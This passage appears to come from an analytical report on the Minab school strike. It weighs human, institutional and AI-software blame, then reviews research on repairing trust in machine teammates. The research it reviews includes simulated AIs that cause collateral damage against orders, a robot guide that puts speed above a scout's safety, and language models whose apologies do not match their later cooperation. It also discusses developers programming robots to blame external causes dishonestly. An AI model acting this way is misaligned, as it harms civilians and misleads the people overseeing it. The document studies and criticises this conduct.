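Albergotti's sources say the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The Minab base was a deliberate target (one that planners select in advance), and it was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be true, since software can suggest sites that people listed years earlier, but neither establishes that the software suggested the school.

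### From a database entry to a strike

The school building had once belonged to the naval base. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, and a fence and a separate entrance to the school in 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The school had brightly painted walls, a sports field marked on the asphalt and a long-standing presence online. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still coded the building as a military target when it sent the data to Central Command.

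Reports differ on what the military thought the building was. In a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one source said officials had identified it as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, calls it a naval facility.

According to the same Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

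The images used to check the target were seven years old, according to New York Times reporting that The Decoder cites. That would date them to about 2019, three years after the fence and separate entrance became visible from space. If both reports are right, even the old images could have raised doubts about the building. Albergotti suggests that reviewers did not question the label because they had little reason to unless they compared newer images with older ones. The age of the images may therefore matter less than the lack of any routine comparison.

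The Maven software's role is the least certain part of the causal account. Officials told The New York Times that the strike probably resulted from human error. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven took in the old label without verifying it. In that case, Maven would not have created the error, but it might have "laundered" it by making a decade-old classification look like fresh analysis. No published evidence shows what Maven displayed about this building.

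Several people could have caught the mistake before the strike. Officers at Central Command turned the agency's data into coordinates, reportedly without checking whether it was current. Military lawyers normally examine the target list, and reviewers recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before an attack. A reviewer who notices an anomaly can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. Commanders can also request target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence. It is unclear whether anyone requested either. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

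*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Defense One argues that the school strike shows that Maven moves targets along faster than humans can validate them. But haste is hard to excuse here, because the United States chose when to attack and the building had been separate from the base for about ten years.

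The pressure may have started before the first missile was launched. Consortium News' *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders ignored warnings about old target data out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists. The New Arab, citing the same investigation, adds that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

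Staff cuts may also have contributed. The Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm in August 2022 and hired about 166 people for this work, but eliminated their posts under Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). The GAO found that a separate office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Fewer people were therefore available to question targets, but this does not show that any of them would have examined this one, and the wrong entry survived the years when the civilian-harm programme was running.

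### Humans, the Pentagon or overreliance on AI

Commentators began blaming AI within days, partly because Anthropic and the Pentagon had just quarrelled in public over military uses of Claude. Three later accounts assign the blame differently.

| Account | Basis | Main fault | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, March | Former officials and people familiar with the campaign | Analysts missed changes at the site and public information about the school | Probably none; AI might have caught the error |
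| Crootof, April | Legal and policy analysis | The Pentagon kept a flawed targeting process and scrapped safeguards | Possible, but not the underlying problem |
| Bloomberg, September | Officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review | Several failures, including old intelligence | People relied on it too much |

Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026) reports that Bloomberg listed outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI as failures. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds staffing cuts. Erfan's headline overstates the evidence, because the Pentagon has published no such conclusion and excessive trust in AI is only one of the four failures.

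Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates the origin of the error from the failure to catch it. Albergotti's sources mainly explain how a school got onto a target list. Overreliance on AI could explain why nobody removed it. O'Connor's sources combine the two ideas. Former officials told him that AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, while the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up.

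Crootof's account is compatible with both. Someone at the Pentagon decided how to maintain the database, which software to buy and how much checking to require, so overreliance on AI would itself be an institutional failure. She argues that blaming the technology would be a mistake even if investigators confirmed that it played a part. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, partly supports her. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, which places more of the blame on the officers in charge of this operation.

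Albergotti's and Bloomberg's sources disagree about whether AI contributed to this strike. Reviewers cannot have trusted an AI too much if they never used it on this target. But if the Pentagon assigned fewer people to check target lists because it expected software to do that work, overreliance on AI could have contributed even if Maven never analysed the building.

Bloomberg's sources were probably better informed than Albergotti's. Albergotti published 18 days after the strike, when the investigation had barely begun, whereas Bloomberg spoke to people involved in the review. Both sets of sources are anonymous, though, and officials might find it convenient to put some of the blame on software.

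### Agency, control and knowledge at each step

To help sort these accounts, the table applies two conditions of blameworthiness, control and knowledge, as far as the reports allow. It leaves out the condition of agency because every person in the chain had it.

| Person or group | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst who wrote the 2019 note | Could report the change; may have been unable to correct the database | Knew that the site had changed |
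| Managers of the target database | Could link the tools and correct entries | Had the GAO's warning from 2020 |
| Officers and reviewers at Central Command | Could ask for newer images or vetting | Could have found the school in public sources |
| Military lawyers | Could question a target | Probably saw only the old label |
| Senior commanders | Could postpone attacks on unverified targets | Had warnings about old data, according to CNN's sources |
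| Pentagon leaders | Set staffing and safeguards | Knew what they had cut, but probably not that this entry was wrong |

Maven does not meet the agency condition, although it may have helped cause the deaths. Blaming the software would overlook the people who chose its data and decided how far to trust it.

The analyst has the strongest defence, having noticed the change and written it down, and would deserve blame only if he or she knew that nobody would act on the note and did nothing more. The managers of the database have a weaker defence because, even without knowing about this school, they could have known that a system full of manual entries would contain old ones.

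Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so a simple internet search might have been enough for reviewers to identify it. Whether they deserve blame for not searching depends on how many targets each had to review and what their instructions were. If a reviewer had an afternoon for a handful of sites, the omission looks careless. If reviewers had hundreds of sites and were told to confirm only the coordinates, most of the fault would lie with whoever set the task.

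CNN's claim about senior commanders is the most damaging because, if true, they had reason to think that some targets were out of date and could have held back the doubtful ones. They would then have to answer for the risk even if they did not know which building was a school, just as they would if they used a weapon with a known error rate.

Control may also have changed during the attack. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the first missile and the later ones. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, said the second missile struck less than a minute after the first. Other witnesses say that between missiles the principal moved children to a prayer room and phoned their parents. If Zakeri is right, nobody in the United States had time to recognise the mistake and react. If the gap was longer, it matters whether anyone was watching and could have stopped the next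 missile.

### Legal analyses of the strike

Lawyers largely agree that US forces failed to take adequate precautions. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the use of years-old data about a fixed building, which satellites could photograph freely, with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. The United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief as a defence, but a belief that nobody checked may not count as reasonable.

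They disagree more about war crimes. In March, Just Security found the crime of intentionally attacking civilian objects a poor fit, since nobody in the chain appeared to know that the building was a school. The UN mission relied on a different crime, launching an indiscriminate attack, and treated recklessness as sufficient. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's finding that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". Anzalone also writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school building, which is accurate only in the sense that US forces aimed at the building they hit. The mission rejected the idea that the missiles had missed the base, but it did not find that the attackers knew children were inside.

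Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. CNN's reporting would strengthen that case, because recklessness usually means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and warnings that commanders received and ignored would be much better evidence of this than the age of a database entry.

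The same warnings matter for command responsibility, which Just Security said was unlikely to apply without evidence that someone had specifically warned commanders about the wrong label. That standard is somewhat high, because the Rome Statute holds military commanders liable for what they should have known and requires conscious disregard of information only for civilian superiors. But prosecutors would still have to prove that a subordinate committed a crime, so a chain of honest mistakes would not be enough.

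According to Just Security, the American military offence of dereliction of duty is a more realistic basis for prosecution. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, even if only through negligence. They would not have to prove intent to hit a school. The offence does not cover civilian officials, and it is easiest to prove against someone with a narrow, well-documented task, such as the officer who prepared the coordinates. That officer could become a moral crumple zone if the people who ignored the warnings or failed to fix the database faced no consequences.

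Crootof is concerned that the families may receive nothing even if a court convicts someone. She proposes compensating civilians for accidents in war without requiring proof of a crime. This would also give armed forces a financial reason to prevent such mistakes.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Maven's records for this target would be the best evidence for settling the dispute over AI's role. They could show whether the software suggested or ranked the building, whether it displayed the date of the intelligence, and how long reviewers spent on the target. If reviewers saw a high-confidence recommendation with no date and approved it in seconds, Bloomberg's sources would be right about overreliance, and the display's designers would share the blame. If planners took the building from the old list and used Maven only to assign missiles to it, Albergotti's sources would be closer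 to the truth.

How much blame senior commanders deserve would likewise depend on the wording of the warnings. Their conduct would be far worse if a message had named the Minab site than if it had said only that some entries were old. Even a general warning could be damning if it included an estimate of how many entries were affected and how long an update would take.

Crootof's account depends less on either record, because the Pentagon designed the process regardless of what the software displayed. Evidence that one officer ignored rules requiring a current image and a search of public sources would weaken her account. The 2019 note makes such a violation unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the government already had the correct information but no way to pass it to the people choosing targets.

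## Repairing trust after a machine teammate fails

US forces continued planning strikes in Iran after the attack on the school in Minab, although the replacement for their faulty target database was years behind schedule. Whether officers should have kept trusting the database, and any software that drew on it, depended on what had gone wrong and whether anyone had fixed it. Most research on trust after a failure deals with the smaller problem of what a machine can say to the people it works with.

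### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another agent's actions. It can differ from reliance, which means depending on that agent in practice. An officer ordered to use a targeting program has to rely on it even if he or she distrusts it. A pilot may trust an uncrewed wingman and still leave it behind because the mission does not need it. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make an agent worth trusting. Questionnaires measure only perceived trustworthiness, and people can misjudge how much trust a machine deserves.

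Psychologists usually divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, describe ability as the skill and knowledge a task requires. Benevolence means that an agent's intentions and priorities match those of the person who trusts it, and integrity means that it keeps to principles that person finds acceptable. A robot might be excellent at finding mines but lack benevolence because its software ranks speed above the safety of the soldier behind it. Kox and colleagues trace such priorities back to the robot's developers.

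According to Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman found that the words people use to talk about trust fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Words in the reliable and capable groups express performance trust, which is close to a belief in ability, while those in the sincere and ethical groups express moral trust, which roughly covers benevolence and integrity.

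A weapon can deserve trust in one respect but not in another. Wood imagines a targeting system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but never checks whether civilians are nearby. Another system might strike less reliably because its designers made it hold back when civilians are present. Wood argues that it makes no sense to ask which is more trustworthy without saying in what respect. Trust also depends on the mission, since an army fighting another army may trust a highly lethal drone that peacekeepers would not want near them.

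### Performance violations and moral violations

A mine-detecting robot commits a performance violation, a failure of competence, when it leads a patrol over a buried bomb because its sensor is too weak. An armed drone commits a moral violation when it detects children beside a missile launcher and attacks anyway, although it could have waited for them to leave.

In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), an experiment on working with robots, violations of integrity reduced moral trust more, while failures of competence mainly affected performance trust. However, *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* describes a spillover effect, in which a failure of competence in one area makes people doubt an agent's integrity in another.

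Rebuilding trust tends to be harder than gaining it. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, a 2025 paper on online medical advice, explains that people often presume at first that an agent is trustworthy. After a violation they are angry and fear further harm, so trust can fall below its starting level, leaving more to rebuild.

### How apologies, denials, explanations and promises should work

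Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, define four ways a robot can try to repair trust. Suppose a drone's software labels a farm truck as a missile launcher, and the crew destroys the truck.

- An apology expresses remorse or regret. It should persuade the crew that the agent recognises the harm and wants to avoid repeating it.
- A denial rejects the blame and often moves it elsewhere, for instance to another unit that supplied the wrong coordinates. If the crew believes this, it has no reason to think worse of the drone.
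- An explanation gives the reason for the failure, such as a low sun that hid the shape of the truck. The crew can then predict when the mistake might happen again and take precautions.
- A promise states an intention to behave differently, such as requesting a second image before labelling a vehicle. It gives the crew a reason to expect better than the record suggests.

Methods of repairing trust overlap in practice. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (2022) lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an acknowledgement of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. One experimenter's apology may therefore include everything another calls an explanation, which makes their results hard to compare.

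Research on people suggests that the best way to repair trust depends on the type of violation. *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* describes experiments by Kim and colleagues on job candidates with a past violation. Apologising restored trust better than denial when the violation concerned ability, but denial worked better when it concerned integrity. This is probably because competent people sometimes make mistakes, so admitting one reveals little, while admitting a single dishonest act suggests a dishonest person.

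Robots do not clearly follow this pattern. Kox and colleagues cite some experiments that fit it and one that found the opposite. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) cites a review by Esterwood and Robert that found no consistency in the effects.

### An AI teammate that caused collateral damage

The experiment behind Lyons and colleagues' doubts about repair involved a moral violation. In *Towards Ethical AI* (Schelble, Lopez and colleagues, 2022), 40 teams of two participants and one autonomous teammate each completed three missions in a simulated task. As Lyons and colleagues describe the scenario, the team had orders to avoid collateral damage in an air-to-ground strike, but the unethical AI caused a great deal of it. In other teams, the AI acted ethically. The AI then either apologized or gave a denial.

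Schelble and colleagues measured how much each participant trusted the AI, the human teammate and the team. They also measured how ethical the AI seemed and how well the team performed. Participants with an unethical AI trusted it and the team significantly less, and they considered it much less ethical. Neither the apology nor the denial restored their trust. Yet the AI's conduct was unrelated to the team's score, and teams with an unethical AI finished their missions faster.

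A commander who saw only the scores and times would therefore have preferred the unethical AI. If armed forces evaluate machine teammates on such measures, they need to count harm to civilians separately. Otherwise, the crew's loss of trust in an AI that scores well will look irrational.

The study's design limits what it can show about trust repair, because the unethical AI committed a violation in every mission. By the second mission, participants had heard an apology or a denial and then watched the AI do wrong again. Their refusal to trust it was reasonable, and it is little evidence of how they would have treated an AI that apologised once and then behaved well. All the teams also received either an apology or a denial, so the study cannot show whether either worked better than saying nothing.

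*The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment from the same research group. It also used three missions and teams of two people and an AI, which a researcher played. Unethical acts affected nearly every measure of trust, but trust in the AI was back to its Mission 1 level by Mission 3. This does not show that trust recovered from the first unethical act, because the researchers measured trust after each mission, so the Mission 1 level already included that act's effect. Participants may simply have become used to the AI's behaviour, which would be worrying if the AI were part of a weapon.

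Some people also distinguish moral trust in a machine from trust in its performance. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* (2022) describes focus groups with people who had just worked with a simulated AI that committed ethical violations. Apologies and denials did not repair their trust, but participants said the AI could still be trusted to perform tasks. A military crew that felt this way might keep using a machine it considered immoral, so continued use is poor evidence that trust has returned.

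### A fault of character, duty or obedience

Lyons and colleagues class the strike as a violation of virtue ethics. The strike also broke an order and a duty to protect civilians, and the right way to repair trust depends on which of these descriptions is used.

If the main problem is disobedience, the commander needs to know whether the AI will follow the next order. Engineers can test this by giving it many kinds of orders, including some that protect nobody, such as an order to spare an empty bridge that the army wants to use later.

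If the main problem is the breach of the duty to civilians, the software would need limits that apply whatever the order. The strike would have been wrong even if the commander had allowed it, and an AI that follows every order is dangerous under a commander who gives a criminal one. The families of the dead would have the strongest claim to an apology, but experiments measure only whether the machine's teammates accept one.

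If the strike reveals a bad character, teammates will expect the same indifference in other tasks, and fixing one behaviour will not reassure them. For software, it is more useful to find out how many kinds of decision the fault affects. An incorrect table of blast sizes affects one kind, while a training method that rewarded the AI for destroying targets and ignored civilian deaths could affect many.

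The incorrect table would make the strike a performance violation, even though it looked like a moral one to the team. Participants in the experiment saw an AI cause damage it was supposed to avoid, and some may have concluded that it was incompetent.

Some evidence suggests that disobedience alone does not make a violation hard to repair. In an online experiment by Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, explanations increased trust in an AI that disobeyed orders but reduced trust in one that lied, according to a summary by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. An explanation can show that the AI had a good reason to disobey, whereas explaining a lie confirms that the AI meant to mislead.

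This pattern fits the robot that kept its ability rating by explaining why it had departed from its operator's plan. In that experiment, published by Lyons and other colleagues in 2023, the explanation also limited the fall in trust. It probably worked because it corrected a misunderstanding by showing that the departure was sensible, which left little fault to forgive. An AI that has killed civilians against orders could benefit in the same way only if it had an equally good reason.

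### Errors and deliberate choices on patrol

Kox and colleagues directly compared an error with a deliberate choice in a study funded by the Dutch Ministry of Defence. In a video game that resembled a military reconnaissance mission, 44 students played scouts. Half followed a virtual human soldier and half followed a four-legged robot. The guide was supposed to detect explosives and lead the scout around them. A researcher controlled either guide from another room.

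Each participant completed two missions. In both, the guide first avoided an explosive, but later a bomb went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. In one mission, the guide then said it had given bad advice because its sensor was too weak. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because time was short. Both messages acknowledged that the scout had been in danger. Participants rated the guide from 1 to 5 at three points.

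| Explanation and time of rating | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: before the explosion | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Error: after the explosion | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Error: after the explanation | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Choice: before the explosion | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Choice: after the explosion | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Choice: after the explanation | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

After the guide admitted an error, its ratings for benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels, and its ability rating partly recovered. When it instead explained that it had made a choice, its ability rating rose, integrity barely changed and benevolence fell further. Participants had become less sure of the guide's good intentions when the bomb went off, and this explanation confirmed their suspicion.

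This is better evidence that moral violations resist verbal repair than Schelble and colleagues' experiment is, because the guide put speed above safety only once. The choice was also more realistic than the selfish or deceitful behaviour used in many robot experiments. But soldiers might judge it less harshly than students did, since officers often accept some danger to a patrol for the sake of a mission.

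Participants rated the human and the robot about equally throughout. Kox and colleagues had expected people to judge a robot more harshly for errors and a human more harshly for choices. They suspect this difference did not appear because both guides were virtual characters that could not hold a conversation.

Kox and colleagues cite earlier research which found that explanations can repair trust when they come with an expression of regret. The guide in their own study never expressed regret, but they think its admission of failure may have worked as an apology, so it may be enough for a machine to admit fault without saying it is sorry.

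Participants rated the guide's ability higher after they learned that its sensor was too weak, although nobody had replaced the sensor. Some apparently judged the guide separately from its equipment, even when the guide was a robot and the sensor was part of it. A soldier who did the same would think the robot competent and follow it into the same danger again.

### Repeated failures and the size of the effect

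Machines often fail more than once, so Esterwood and Robert tested repeated trust repairs in *Three strikes and you are out!* (2023). According to Innovation Toronto, 240 participants worked with a robot that made mistakes and used one of the four strategies to repair trust. Robert told the University of Michigan that trust could not be fully restored after three violations and attempted repairs.

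*When Robots Say No* (2025) offers a less pessimistic explanation, that the failures may have followed each other too quickly for trust to recover between them. If so, the experiment does not establish a limit of three failures. It still resembles some military situations, because a patrol cannot wait for its confidence to return before taking the robot's next piece of advice.

Two 2026 papers summarise earlier experiments on repeated robot failures. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring perceived ability and integrity as failures accumulate, and a denial can be worse than no repair. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that trust fell more when a robot broke a promise to improve than when it had not responded to its first failure. It also lists an explanation combined with an apology among the most effective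 strategies in earlier research.

That strategy may still achieve little. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes Esterwood and Robert's meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Every study included a group for which the robot attempted no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best. The overall effect of repair was statistically significant, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

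This result may look so much worse than those of some individual experiments because it comes from a comparison with no repair. The guide in Kox and colleagues' experiment always gave an explanation, so part of the recovery in trust they measured might have happened without one, as the shock of the explosion wore off. Their results on the difference between an error and a choice are more secure, because any recovery over time would have affected both missions.

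A robot may repair trust better by compensating people for harm than by talking about it. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) compared an apology, a denial, an explanation, compensation and silence after moral and performance violations, and found compensation the most effective. A military robot could compensate a soldier for a wasted hour by taking over a later watch, but it could not compensate anyone for a death, and soldiers might distrust a machine that seemed to try.

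### Apologies by language models

Language models can apologise fluently, so it is more important to know whether their later behaviour matches the apology. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Apology to Action* with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player receives 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives none and the other player receives 10. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

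The two agents always ran on the same model, and the researchers told them how the previous round had supposedly gone. Each agent decided whether to apologise and gave a reason, saw the other's decision, and then chose again. The table shows the results for cases in which one agent had defected against a cooperative partner and then apologised.

| Model | Apologising agent then cooperated | Partner then cooperated |
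|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Claude's apologies helped predict whether it would cooperate, because it cooperated only 41 percent of the time in this situation when it did not apologise. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised for their own defections almost every time, so their behaviour with and without an apology cannot be usefully compared. After both agents had defected, Mistral was less likely to cooperate if it had apologised (49 percent of the time) than if it had not (94 percent).

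Mistral also apologised when its partner had wronged it. In all 30 of these games where the agents had no information about earlier rounds, both agents apologised and then defected. When Mistral apologised after its own defection and gave "repair trust" as its reason, about half of the games still ended in mutual defection.

In a second experiment, an apologising agent could take on part of the other agent's penalty. After one agent had defected, apologies with this compensation led to mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not for Claude or Mistral. An apology with compensation is therefore not a reliable signal across models either.

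The experiments establish that the same words can predict good behaviour from one model and bad behaviour from another, but they do not measure trust, because no humans took part. An officer who hears an apology from a language-model teammate needs to know what that model has usually done after apologising. If a new model replaces it, the officer's experience with the old one could be misleading, even if the two sound the same.

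### Pilots as parents of a developing machine

Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers. For *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023) instead interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics. The pilots saw themselves as parents of a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might not trust it less after an unethical act. They probably would lose trust if it acted unethically once they believed it had matured.

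To trust the machine again, the pilots would want to understand how it had processed the situation, but they worried that they couldn't. They would also expect it to indicate that it was improving or planned to improve. They would therefore want both an explanation and a promise, and a promise is risky when the machine is likely to fail again.

The comparison with parents is attractive because pilots who feel responsible for a machine will probably supervise it closely. It is also dangerous, because parents tolerate mistakes so that a child can learn, and a weapon that is still learning can kill people who never agreed to that risk. The pilots' patience makes sense in a simulator or on a test range, but if an immature machine acts unethically in combat, that is a reason to withdraw it.

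It is also not obvious when a machine is mature enough to be responsible for itself. Children become responsible for themselves as they learn to understand and answer for their conduct, whereas a software update can make a machine better or worse overnight. A pilot who gradually came to see a machine wingman as mature might also begin to feel less responsible for it, even if nothing in the machine had changed to justify this.

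Wood suggests treating opaque military systems more like working dogs, with humans as their handlers. A handler learns what a dog can do, trains with it and remains responsible for it throughout its working life. Treating machines this way avoids the expectation that responsibility will eventually pass to them. Wood accepts the comparison is imperfect and hopes people will eventually regard such systems as collaborators.

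The interviews are too few to show how common the parental attitude is, and the pilots were mostly imagining future machines. The interviews are more useful for deciding what to ask in a larger survey than for predicting how a squadron would react to a real failure.

### Trust when the fault remains

An apology that restores people's trust in a machine is undesirable if the machine is still faulty. The aim should be calibrated trust, which matches what the machine can and will do in the situation at hand. People accept bad advice when they trust a machine too much and reject good advice when they trust it too little. Kox and colleagues regard a fall in trust after a malfunction as a useful adaptation. By that standard, it may have been good that their participants became less confident in a guide that put speed first, because they had learned something true about its priorities.

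Calibrating trust after a failure sometimes means raising it. Suppose Auto GCAS pulls an F-16 up unnecessarily and the annoyed pilot switches it off for the next flight. If false alarms are rare, the pilot is safer with the system on, even if engineers never eliminate them. An explanation that persuades the pilot to switch it back on is justified if it honestly states how often false alarms occur, because it raises the pilot's trust to the level the system deserves, given its fault.

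The same explanation could be used dishonestly. *When Robots Say No* cites an experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation attributed a robot's failure to external factors and the least effective attributed it to a lack of integrity. A developer who wanted only to increase trust would program every robot to blame external factors, such as the weather, whatever the real cause. Soldiers would then learn nothing about the robot's real faults and would trust it most when they should be asking for repairs.

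For this reason, an experiment that measures only how much trust returns cannot identify the best repair strategy. Researchers could give half the participants a machine whose fault is gone and the other half a machine that still has the fault, with the same message. A good strategy would increase trust in the first machine without increasing it in the second. A plain apology should do badly on this test, because its wording is the same in both cases.

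### Apologies without remorse

A targeting program that displays the word "sorry" may also suggest a feeling that does not exist, even if the program works well. An apology normally expresses remorse, and there is no good evidence that such a program feels any.

People's reactions make this objection harder to dismiss. Esterwood and Robert reported in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023) that a robot's apologies were better at repairing trust among people who ascribed more conscious experience to it. So were its denials, which suggests that these people take a robot's statements more seriously. The researchers measured these beliefs but did not manipulate them, so another trait could explain the result. But if an apology works partly because people wrongly think the robot feels something, designers who rely on it are exploiting a false belief.

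One reply is that everyone understands an automated apology as a convention. Passengers who hear a recorded apology for a late train take it to come from the railway company. A drone's message could work in the same way, as a polite acknowledgement on behalf of the people who built and deployed it. This is reasonable for a delayed delivery of supplies, but it becomes less convincing as the machine talks more like a person. After a death, an automated apology is grotesque, and the people responsible should speak for themselves.

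Software can honestly offer only some of the six parts of an apology. It can honestly explain a failure if its logs support the explanation, and offer repair if it has the authority to carry it out. It can honestly promise to act differently only if something has changed, usually because engineers changed it. Current software cannot honestly express regret, and asking for forgiveness implies a relationship it does not have. Acknowledging responsibility is risky because people already tend to blame machines, and a machine that accepts the blame could draw attention away from a supplier who skipped a test or a commander who set an impossible pace.

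The person who receives an apology matters too. *AI apology* (2025), a review of research from 2020 to 2023, lists the recipient as one of five elements of an apology, along with the offender, the offence, the interaction and the outcome. In military experiments the recipient is a teammate. A soldier can forgive a robot for leading a patrol into danger, but cannot forgive it on behalf of a family whose house it destroyed. That family should hear from a representative of the state, who can also arrange compensation and answer questions about what happened.

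### Correction, retesting and a reduced role

*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* defines trust repair as an act by the autonomous system. That definition leaves out the most reliable way to repair trust, which is for people to limit what the machine does while they find the fault, correct it and test the correction.

To repair trust, a correction has to fix the cause of the failure. If the Pentagon fixed the entry for the Minab school but left thousands of other old entries unchecked, officers would have no more reason to trust the target list than before. Similarly, when drones share software, the one that made a mistake is no more dangerous than the others, so correcting it alone is not enough.

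Retesting is necessary because a few good missions are weak evidence that a fault has been fixed. Suppose a wingman's software ignores a no-strike boundary in 1 of every 100 attacks. Even if engineers changed nothing, it would have a 97 percent chance (0.99³) of completing three attacks in a row without this error. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100, testers would need 299 successive attacks without the error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. For an error rate below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000. Most of these tests would have to be simulated, and they would count only if the simulated conditions resembled those in which the error occurred.

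Pilots cannot gather this much evidence from their own flights, so they have to trust someone else's tests. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* mentions third-party certification as one way to support trust. Independent testing also partly answers the worry that pilots will not understand a machine's processing. They do not need to follow the calculations inside a neural network if a tester can state under which conditions the software failed, what engineers changed and how often it has failed since. The tester must be free to report bad results, because otherwise the certificate is no better evidence than an apology.

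*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on human-AI teams, recommends that AI teammates make their reasoning and corrective actions visible when trust is threatened. It also advises against social cues that inflate people's expectations and so make later errors more disappointing. A short notice about a software change would follow this advice better than a friendly voice that apologises.

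A reduced role protects people while the tests are under way. A wingman that has attacked the wrong building could still search for air defences and relay radio signals while the human pilot chooses every target. The pilot could keep performance trust in the tasks the machine still does well without having to extend moral trust to a decision it recently got wrong. The commander could return the wingman's old tasks one at a time as test results came in. This arrangement also limits the harm if engineers have misdiagnosed the fault.

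Barring a machine wingman from attacking gives the pilot more to do and may leave a crewed aircraft exposed. *Robot*, a University of Michigan article about the experiment on repeated failures, also raises the concern that a robot that has improved may never get the chance to show it, because people work around it. Commanders can reduce this risk by announcing in advance which test results would restore the machine's role. But if engineers cannot find the cause of a wrongful strike or reproduce the failure in testing, the software should not choose targets again, even if its crew has forgiven it.

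## Whether people want machines to make moral decisions in war

Some people think a machine should never choose whom to kill, so they may not want software back in its old role even after it has passed every retest. Lyons and colleagues count this attitude among the challenges of applying human ethics to machines. As evidence, they cite experiments on who ought to make moral decisions and experiments on whether people will bet money on a human's forecasts or an algorithm's. The two kinds of experiment measure different preferences, and people's stated reasons for favouring humans differed between them.

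### Three kinds of preference

A preference for humans over machines can be a belief about who should make a decision, a choice about whose advice to follow, or opposition to a type of weapon. Someone may favour humans in one sense and machines in another. Suppose a voter believes that only a human officer should order an air strike. She might still trust a mapping program more than a sergeant to choose a safe road through a war zone. She could also, without contradicting herself, consider autonomous weapons wrong but want her country to buy them because its enemy has them and she thinks losing the war would be worse.

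Researchers study who people think should make moral decisions by asking them to rate how acceptable a decision-maker is. They study reliance by recording whose advice people follow, and support for weapons by polling. A finding about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

### Who should decide on a drone strike

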